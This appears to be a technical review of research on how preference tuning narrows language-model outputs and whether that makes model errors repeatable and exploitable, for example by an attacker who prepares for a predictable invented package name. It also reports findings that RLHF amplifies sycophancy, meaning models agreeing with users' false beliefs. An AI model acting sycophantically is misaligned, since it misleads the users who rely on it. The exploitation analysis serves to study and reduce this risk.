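# Whether reduced output diversity from preference tuning makes model errors more predictable and exploitable

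## What are output diversity, preference tuning and a predictable error?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the same prompt twice, it often produces two different answers, because the software around it draws each answer partly at random from continuations to which the model assigns a high probability. Output diversity is how much those answers differ in wording or meaning. Developers turn a raw model into an assistant by training it further. Part of that training, preference tuning, relies on judgements about which of two answers is better. Preference-tuned models tend to give less varied answers than the models they started from. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse or diversity collapse.

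Someone who wants one good answer loses little when a model's outputs become less varied, but the change may create a security problem. If a model that gets something wrong does so in the same way every time, anyone who knows the mistake can prepare to exploit it, and if several companies' models make the same mistake, the same preparation works against all of them. Whether this happens is an empirical question with several parts, which are easy to confuse because "consistent", "uniform" and "predictable" seem to mean the same thing.

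### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a sampler draws one token, and the calculation starts again with that token added to the text. An unusual draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the front-runners. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature, the token's probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

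| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. Very high temperatures make all tokens almost equally likely, and at temperature 0 the sampler always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025).

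Temperature rescales scores that the model has already computed, whereas training changes the scores themselves. If the gap between two tokens' scores is wide enough, the higher-scoring token remains much likelier at any ordinary temperature. With a ten-point lead, it is about 22,000 times likelier than its nearest rival at temperature 1 and still about 150 times likelier at temperature 2. Diversity figures for two models are therefore comparable only at matched settings. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 from every model they compared, even though the recommended setting for their base model is 1.0.

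### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model is awkward to talk to. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Everything developers do to the model after pretraining is called post-training, which has three main parts.

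Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example prompts with good answers, so that it learns to reply.

Preference tuning trains a language model to produce answers that, judged as a whole, would be preferred to other answers. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in line with those judgements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

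Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model so that its answers pass an automatic check more often, such as a comparison with the known solution to a maths problem. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe that kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking program. RLVR is not preference tuning, because it doesn't use judgements about which of two answers is better.

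*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that reinforcement learning encourages a model to give high-scoring answers with high probability, whereas supervised training encourages it to match the spread of answers in its data. This is a reason to expect preference tuning and RLVR to narrow a model's outputs, and it does not apply to SFT, but it does not settle how much each of the two stages contributes.

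The stages also don't always come in the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes several open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one branch of OLMo 3 skipped SFT. Lambert's book describes some 2026 recipes that differ even more from the simple sequence, in which developers train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and use them all to teach a single final model. Comparing a base model with a finished product therefore measures the effect of all of post-training. To attribute a difference to preference tuning, a researcher needs the intermediate copies.

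### How researchers measure diversity

The simplest measures of output diversity count the distinct token sequences, for example those one to five tokens long, in a model's answers to one prompt. Longer answers contain more distinct sequences by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues divide the count by the number expected from random draws.

Counts of this kind can mislead badly. Take two answers to a question about what is visible from the Moon:

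- "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon."
- "Astronauts standing on the lunar surface can see China's Great Wall."

Together the two sentences contain 19 two-word sequences, 18 of them distinct, because only "Great Wall" occurs in both. The answers have almost no phrasing in common, but they make the same false claim.

Sentence embeddings capture meaning better than word-based measures do. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes for a passage, and passages with similar content get similar lists. The usual diversity score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. It is near 0 when the answers mean much the same thing and near 1 when they are unrelated. Word-based and embedding-based scores can move in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the fully trained reasoning version of Olmo 3 used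 more varied language than the base model but wrote stories that were more alike in content. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), converts the same similarities into a number of answers, which is easier to picture than an average distance. It uses a table of the similarity between every pair among n answers, scaled so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1. (Eigenvalues measure how much of the table's content lies along each independent direction.) The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. It ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). A score of 3 means that the set is as varied as three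 completely dissimilar answers. Nine identical answers and one wholly different answer score about 1.4.

The single-cluster rate is the share of questions on which all of a model's sampled answers mean the same thing. Of the diversity measures, it is the most closely related to repeated errors. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) samples ten answers per question at temperature 1, groups those with the same meaning, and counts the questions that have only one group. The rate is easy to compute for any model on any set of questions because it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

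The single-cluster rate also depends on how answers are grouped. Liu's main rule groups two answers when their overlap in pairs of adjacent characters reaches 0.4. The two Great Wall sentences overlap by roughly 0.3, so the rule would separate them, yet it would group "is visible from the Moon" with "is not visible from the Moon". On 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this rule gave a single-cluster rate of 40%, while grouping by embeddings gave 79%. Liu's sensitivity check is also odd, because the reported rates rise from 28% to 40% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5, although a stricter threshold should put all the answers in one group less often. Comparing a base model with its tuned version under one fixed rule is probably sounder than relying on any of the absolute figures.

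### Error rate, error concentration and error agreement

None of these measures describes a model's mistakes. A model that always gives the same correct answer has no output diversity and no errors. Describing mistakes requires three more quantities, which people often confuse.

The error rate, e, is the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Error concentration is the degree to which a model's wrong answers to a prompt are the same. A convenient measure of it is s, the share of those wrong answers that match the most common one. Error agreement is the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which both are wrong.

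Suppose an attacker can prepare for only one wrong answer in advance, for instance by setting up a malicious download at an address that a model tends to invent. The attack succeeds on a given request with probability e × s, where e is the model's error rate and s is the share of its errors that give the prepared answer. If a model is wrong 4% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over a hundred wrong answers, s is 1% and the attack succeeds on 0.04% of requests, or 400 in a million. If another model is equally accurate but 60% of its errors are the same wrong answer, an attacker who prepares for that answer succeeds on 2.4% of requests, or 24,000 in a million.

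Concentration also makes the error easier to discover. An attacker who repeatedly asks the second model the question will see its most common mistake after about 42 attempts on average, while the first model has no single most common mistake.

Better accuracy offsets the concentration of errors only if the gain is very large. The concentrated model's error rate would have to fall from 4% to below 0.07% for it to be as poor a target as the scattered one. Narrowing can also lower e while raising s. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes", and note that it does better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. Suppose instead that the model must answer "yes" or "no", and that its 90% confidence is accurate. If it answers in proportion to its confidence, it will be wrong 18% of the time. If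 it always says "yes", it will be wrong on only 10% of questions, but it will repeat those errors on every run.

The example also shows that an average error rate can mislead. A rate of 4% might mean that the model gets every prompt wrong one time in 25, or that it always gets four prompts in a hundred wrong. The product e × s should therefore be calculated separately for each prompt. In the second case, it can be close to 100% on those four prompts and is zero on the rest, so an attacker who can identify the four can succeed far more often than the average suggests.

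*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) formally defines this extreme case. An error is self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further answers, sampled at temperature 0.5, all mean the same as the greedy one. This test is so strict that a wrong answer appearing in 95% of samples would fail it more than half the time. An attacker would be satisfied with a much lower rate.

Two models can each concentrate their errors on a few wrong answers without agreeing with each other. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two models' errors that fall on wrong answer i, and the models answer independently, their error agreement on that prompt is the sum of pᵢ × qᵢ. If both spread their errors evenly over the same hundred wrong answers, their error agreement is 1%. If each instead puts 60% of its errors on one answer and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99, agreement is about 36% when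 they share the same most common wrong answer, but about 0.6% when they don't. High agreement on a prompt therefore requires concentration in both models, but two highly concentrated models may rarely make the same error, in which case an attacker has to prepare for each separately.

### The chain of claims

The argument that preference tuning makes models easier to exploit needs five things to be true.

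1. Preference tuning narrows outputs, and the effect does not really belong to SFT, to RLVR or to the choice of training data.
2. Narrowing concentrates errors. It might not: diversity can fall simply because wrong answers disappear, in which case e drops and s need not move at all.
3. Different developers' models converge on the same errors. Without this, the exposure stops at one model and the products built on it.
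4. Attackers can use the errors. Plenty of repeatable mistakes, such as a wrong date for a battle, are worth nothing to anyone.
5. Restoring diversity would help.

Even if the other claims hold, the last one depends on what the extra variety consists of. A method that cut s from 60% to 30% but raised the error rate from 4% to 8% would leave the attacker's chance at 2.4% and give users twice as many wrong answers.

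## Why does training on preferences concentrate a model's answers?

A model trained on raters' preferences can give one answer almost every time, even if raters only slightly prefer it to another. This happens because of the quantity that preference tuning maximises, and a short formula gives the size of the effect.

### What the training maximises

RLHF adjusts a language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

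Here π is the model in training, and π(y) is the probability that it gives answer y to a given prompt. The reward r(y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and these scores are averaged over the answers the model produces. The reference model, π_ref, is the copy that training starts from, which has usually already gone through SFT.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. It is the average natural log of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the model's own answers. If a model always gives an answer that the reference gives 10% of the time, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The coefficient β is the penalty per unit of divergence, so at β = 0.1 that model's penalty is 0.23 units of reward.

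If training could set the probability of every answer freely, one distribution would score higher than all others:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β). Z cancels when we compare two answers, so their odds in the optimum are their odds in the reference times exp(reward gap/β). A small β therefore turns a small reward gap into a very large difference in probability.

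### From a 60:40 preference to a 98:2 model

Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If 60% of raters prefer the first, the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) substitute this difference into the formula for the optimum. With only two possible answers, each answer's probability is then proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it.

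At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the tuned model gives the favoured one with probability 0.6^10/(0.6^10 + 0.4^10), or about 98%. The minority answer almost disappears because always giving the favoured answer, instead of splitting evenly, would raise the average reward by 0.20 and the penalty by only 0.07.

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Starting from an even reference, the favoured answer's share in the optimum is:

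| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues also argue that tuning removes harmless variety, such as the choice between two synonyms that people like almost equally. By their formula, though, this depends on β. If people prefer one option 52:48, the tuned model still often uses both at β = 0.1, but almost always picks the preferred one at β = 0.01.

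The result also depends on how often the reference model gives the favoured answer. At β = 0.1, the 60:40 preference raises a 10% share to 87% and a 1% share to 37%.

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. It rearranges the formula so that an answer's reward equals β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant shared by every answer to the prompt. The constant drops out when two answers are compared, so the language model's own probabilities are enough to predict which one raters will prefer. DPO adjusts the model until those predictions fit the recorded judgements. To fit a 60:40 split at β = 0.1, the log-odds between the answers must move by 4.1 from their value under the reference model, which multiplies the odds by about 58, just as RLHF would.

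### Is collapse the target or a failure to reach it?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimal solution to the training objective developers set is often a model with a narrow range of answers, so better optimisation, more data and more computing power would not help. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as one that was equally likely before training.

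The range of β in which two good answers both remain likely can be narrow. In one of their examples, the answers earn rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model produces the first about seven times as often as the second. The optimal policy gives them equal probability at β ≈ 0.13. Well above that value, the first answer is much more likely. At β = 0.01, the second is about ten billion times more likely.

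*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. The mathematics is right, but an answer with a probability of one in 10^43 will practically never appear when someone samples from the model.

When two answers earn equal rewards, however, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. This is usually the case in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. The optimum therefore preserves rare correct answers but doesn't make them more common relative to frequent ones.

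Yet GX-Chen and colleagues saw collapse in this situation when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula predicts total collapse only if the starting model already gave one number almost every time, and it can't explain a run that settles on 2, so something in training must have added to the narrowing.

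Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They study a model that chooses among a few final outcomes and improves its average reward by tiny, exact steps, with no KL penalty. Call an outcome's reward minus the current average reward its advantage. The log-odds of outcome i over outcome j then change at the rate

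pᵢ × advantageᵢ − pⱼ × advantageⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the current probabilities. Because probability multiplies the update, the more common of two equally good outcomes grows faster, which makes it still more common.

Suppose a model gives two right answers probabilities of 50% and 30% and a wrong answer 20%, and right answers earn a reward of 1 while wrong ones earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.2. Each answer's update is its probability times its advantage, which gives 0.10 and 0.06, so the more likely answer is reinforced more although it is no better. Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential, but their equation implies that it slows down. When the wrong answer has fallen to 2%, the right answers are at about 73% and 25%. Their advantage is then only 0.02, and the difference between their updates is about a quarter of what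 it was. The process still ends in collapse, but a real training run may stop long before that.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the training objective from the process of optimising it. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no KL penalty, a model that always gives the same right answer scores the same as one that gives a thousand different right answers, so the objective doesn't favour collapse. Adding a small KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of diversity. As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its right answers unchanged.

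A real network may not be able to represent that filtered distribution exactly, so training has to produce an approximation. Dymetman compares two approximations in a toy problem with three right answers. One keeps the three in their original proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. The other is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. For any β below about 0.06, the second scores higher on the objective, because the five-point gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of nearly all the variety.

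Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, also attribute the concentration to how the model is fitted to its target. Reinforcement learning of this kind minimises the reverse KL, a divergence averaged over the model's own answers. This divergence penalises the model lightly for ignoring part of the target and heavily for giving answers outside it. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction of the divergence matters only if the model is too inflexible to match the target, because a flexible model will match it under either direction.

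The two accounts fit different kinds of training. Preference rewards differ from answer to answer, so the optimum is already narrow, and the exponential weighting of rewards is enough to explain the concentration. When many answers earn exactly the same reward, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the optimum is as varied as the reference model allows. The narrowing must then come from the path training takes or from the network's limits.

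The effect is less clear in practice than in the formulas. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a reward model on real users' prompts. Two ordinary reinforcement learning methods lowered the average number of distinct answers from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the standard errors of about 0.25. An embedding-based diversity score fell somewhat more clearly, from 0.22 to 0.19. The formulas describe the optimum that unlimited training would reach, and these runs evidently stopped far short of it.

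### Raters' taste for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) identify another cause of the narrowing in the raters' judgements themselves, separate from how training uses them. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and tend to believe it. If raters do the same, the more conventional of two equally good answers will get a higher reward. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

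They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α × log π_ref(y), using the reference model's probability to stand for familiarity. The weight α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true usefulness/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among equally useful answers, the tuned model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities raised to the power γ and rescaled. If the reference model splits 50/30/20 between three equally useful answers and γ is 3, the cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and the new split is about 78/17/5. This resembles sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens and is built into the model.

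To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure familiarity and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 (both ±0.07). An increase of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

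In four other preference datasets, a base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched for correctness, so the more probable answers may have been better, and because GPT-4 rather than people judged the pairs in one of the datasets.

The estimate α = 0.57 is for the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so α has to be divided by the answer's length in tokens. For 100-token answers, that gives 0.0057. At β = 0.1, γ is then only 1.06, compared with 6.7 if α is left undivided, and the 50/30/20 split becomes 51/30/19. At β = 0.01, γ is 1.57. The bias looks real, but with answers of ordinary length it sharpens the distribution strongly only when β is very low. It could matter more for short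 answers, if raters are equally biased about those.

### What happens to mistakes

Zhang and colleagues developed their theory for ties between good answers. They exclude erroneous answers in a footnote, saying that a well-trained model is unlikely to produce them. But their formula for the optimum also applies to errors, and its effect on a mistake depends on whether that mistake receives a lower reward than the right answer.

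In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) state that, for a given prompt, a flaw becomes more common in the optimum exactly when the average of exp(r(y)/β) is higher over the reference model's answers with that flaw than over those without it. The flaw becomes less common when that average is lower. With weak optimisation (a high β), this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. With strong optimisation (a low β), the highest rewards in each group largely determine the result, so a few high-reward flawed answers can make the flaw more common even if flawed answers score worse on average.

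They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. If raters prefer agreement, the error earns a higher reward. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They add that a model hardly shifts if it almost never made the mistake before tuning. This offers little protection at low β, because the calculation that raised a favoured answer from 1% to 37% also applies to a favoured mistake.

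Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, makes mistake A 40% of the time, mistake B 20% and mistake C 10%, and an attacker has prepared for mistake A. The table gives the optimum at β = 0.1 for several kinds of rater. As before, e is the error rate, s is the share of errors that are the most common mistake, and their product is the attacker's chance of success.

| Raters' judgements | Right answer | e | s | e × s |
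|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 30% | 70% | 57% | 40% |
| Prefer the right answer 60:40 to every mistake | 96% | 4% | 57% | 2% |
| Cannot tell the four answers apart | 30% | 70% | 57% | 40% |
| Cannot tell them apart, but favour familiar text (γ = 3) | 27% | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| Prefer the right answer and A 60:40 to B and C | 43% | 57% | 99% | 57% |
| Prefer A 60:40 to everything else | 1% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

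When raters recognise all the mistakes, the model narrows sharply and becomes safer, because the errors disappear without becoming more alike. When raters recognise none of them, the reward by itself changes nothing, but a preference for familiar text makes the most likely answer, here mistake A, even more likely. If the right answer had started at 40% and A at 30%, the same sharpening would have made the model right 64% of the time and cut the attacker's chance from 30% to 27%. Sharpening therefore does harm on prompts where the reference model's most likely answer is wrong.

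The most realistic case is probably the one in which raters catch the clumsy mistakes but miss the plausible one. For example, a rater who reads code without running it may reject a garbled package name but accept an invented one that looks right. This case is also the most awkward for developers, because accuracy rises from 30% to 43%, which would look like an improvement on a benchmark, while the attacker's chance of success rises from 40% to 57%.

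Raters' preferences can also make a model fail repeatedly even if the raters never endorse a mistake. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem that only coordinate methods can solve, and training data in which 60% of the solutions raters preferred use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If the reference model is equally likely to use either approach and β = 0.1, the tuned model would try coordinates in fewer than 2% of its attempts. Ten attempts would have only about a 16% chance of including one that uses coordinates.

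The formula should also make models overconfident, since it raises a model's probability for the preferred answer far above the share of raters who prefer it. Slocum and colleagues checked this on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After DPO, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely than before.

These formulas apply to exact texts, but the same mistake can often be worded in many ways. Sharpening could therefore concentrate probability on one wording of a true statement even if false statements, spread over hundreds of wordings, were more common in total. This problem mostly disappears when the answer is a name, number or address with only one spelling.

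### Why two developers' models need not converge

In the formula, each company's optimal model depends only on its own reference model, reward and β, not on any other company's model. If two reference models favour different mistakes, sharpening makes the models differ more.

Suppose two models answer independently and can make the same three mistakes. If both split their errors 50/30/20 in the same order, then when both are wrong, they make the same mistake 38% of the time. Raising both distributions to the power 3 and renormalizing increases this agreement to 64%. If the second model instead puts 30% on the first mistake and 50% on the second, the same change lowers agreement from 34% to 27%.

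Tuning can produce shared errors only if the models' most likely mistakes already coincide or the developers' rewards favour the same ones. Both are plausible. Base models learn from much of the same public text, and the HelpSteer estimates weakly suggest that they agree on what is familiar, because base models from two companies predicted the same raters' choices about equally well. In a summary of their work, Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all answering a request for a coffee joke with the same pun about a mugging. This is only one example, and it doesn't show shared errors because a request for a joke has no wrong answer.

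## Which stage of training narrows the outputs?

The formulas for preference tuning show how much it would narrow outputs if training ran to its optimum, but not how much variety supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has already removed. Early observers wrongly attributed some of this narrowing to RLHF. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post from an AI safety company, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was far more confident in particular answers than the base model, davinci. The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF", but a correction was added after it emerged that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used the same human feedback data in a different way, which turned out to be SFT on answers that people had rated highly. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*,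 found more collapse in this model than in RLHF models, and found that some RLHF models had less predictable outputs than base models.

Human judgements can therefore narrow a model without any preference tuning, if developers use them to choose the examples for SFT.

Later studies reached different conclusions about which stage narrows the outputs. Kirk and colleagues tested RLHF directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), that study found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both within and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions. Karouzos and colleagues list other conflicting findings that attribute the narrowing to DPO in storytelling, SFT in reasoning and the reward-based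 stage in creative tasks.

### One model family, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues ran the most detailed of these comparisons. They took 13 checkpoints (saved copies) of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, coding, maths, story writing and contested questions. One checkpoint is the base model. The other 12 descend from it by three routes:

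- Think models reason at length before answering. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) followed.
- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and RLVR followed here too.
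- RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or training lengths.

The table gives the average change in embedding-based diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
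| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models.

Although the figure for Instruct is −38, its SFT increased diversity. Earlier SFT had left the starting checkpoint with only 38% of the base model's diversity, and further SFT on broader data raised that to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines where the narrowing happens. That is plausible, but the two routes also had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

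DPO reduced diversity most on the tasks where SFT had left the most of it. In the Instruct route, DPO removed 63 points on predicting a program's output, 53 on news summaries and 48 on TruthfulQA. SFT had removed 20 points or fewer on each of these. On HumanEval, a coding test, SFT had already removed 73 points, and DPO removed only 4 more. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's outputs are narrow, the preferred and rejected answers in the training pairs both resemble what it already produces, so DPO changes it little. DPO can even increase diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it added 21 points in the Instruct route, and RLVR then removed 37.

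RL-Zero is the cleanest of the three tests because it used only reinforcement learning. The result fits the earlier argument that when all correct answers earn equal reward, the optimum doesn't have to favour one of them. But the training was weak. The RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 56% for the base model, so most of them may have stayed varied because training barely changed them.

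Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning at length, to test whether that reasoning was making their outputs uniform. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights. But in their figures, the diversity score for summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Those summaries also got worse, with an AI judge preferring them to reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%. Outside summarisation, diversity stayed far below the base model's, so their conclusion mostly holds.

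A second measure shows much less narrowing. It uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other. A score of 0 means that the answers imply each other, 1 means that they are logically unrelated, and a score above 1 means that they tend to contradict each other. Averaged over the 12 tasks outside coding, the score fell from just over 1 for the base model to 0.93 for Think and 0.86 for Instruct. The classifier matches sentences by position, so it can treat two answers as unrelated when they make the same points in a different order. Still, an attacker needs answers that make the same claim, and answers with similar embeddings don't necessarily do so.

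### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A fall in diversity is desirable if the answers that disappeared were wrong. To check for this, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with answers that a program can check and computed the diversity score both for all of a model's answers and for only the correct ones. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the score fell by 0.20 between the base model and Think across all answers, and by 0.13 among correct answers. About 65% of the fall therefore reflects narrowing among correct answers, and the rest comes from the loss of varied wrong answers.

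The paper's text and appendix give different figures for how much of the fall in diversity is real narrowing. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about format, the text gives 83.4%, while the appendix averages work out at 91% to 95%. On MBPP, the text gives 38% and the appendix averages work out at 62% to 65%. The 38% is probably the share due to lost errors, mislabelled as real narrowing. On HumanEval, only about a tenth of the fall is real narrowing. On the maths tasks, the share is roughly 60% to 70% by the appendix figures and slightly less in the text.

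A weakness of the method is that it can measure diversity among correct answers only on prompts where a model produced at least two of them. The base model's HumanEval figure therefore comes from the minority of problems it could solve, which are probably the easier ones, while the tuned models' figures cover most of the test.

The split doesn't show how concentrated the remaining errors are, but the GSM8K results give indirect evidence. Taking the most common of 16 answers raises the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, because the base model often gets a problem wrong on one attempt and right on most others. Doing the same for Think adds only 0.4 points to its 93%. Every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so much of Think's remaining error falls on problems it gets wrong every time. Its wrong answers to those problems may still differ from one attempt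 to the next.

The narrowing came with large gains in quality. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred stories from the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, while the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Most of the quality gain came with SFT, when win rates reached 97% for Think and 93% for Instruct. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety in stories but won only 49% to 55% of comparisons.

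DPO also improved performance on some tasks. On the news summaries, it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by 53 points but raised the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the references from 20% to 95%. A gain that large gives developers a strong reason to accept the loss of diversity.

### Does SFT create the favourite answers or uncover them?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that a model picks up its favourite answers in pretraining and that SFT merely brings them out. They put 100 open-ended requests to four models and drew 50 answers to each request after every stage of post-training. The table shows the average similarity between a model's answers, where 1 would mean that their embeddings were identical:

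| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Answers are already similar after SFT, and the later stages mostly change the overall level of similarity. Ranking the requests by how similar their answers were gives nearly the same order from one stage to the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. But the table doesn't include the base models, which don't reliably answer a plain request, so it can't show whether SFT made answers more similar or by how much. Two answers to the same request are also somewhat similar just because they share a subject, which makes an absolute similarity score such as 0.8 hard to interpret.

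Fortier and colleagues therefore trained a model themselves, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and a small SFT set of 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The metaphors taught the format "X is a Y" without supplying any of the answers. The trained model still repeated certain images, most often comparing time to a river and doubt to a shadow. Across the five topics, the most common image made up 39% of the answers on average.

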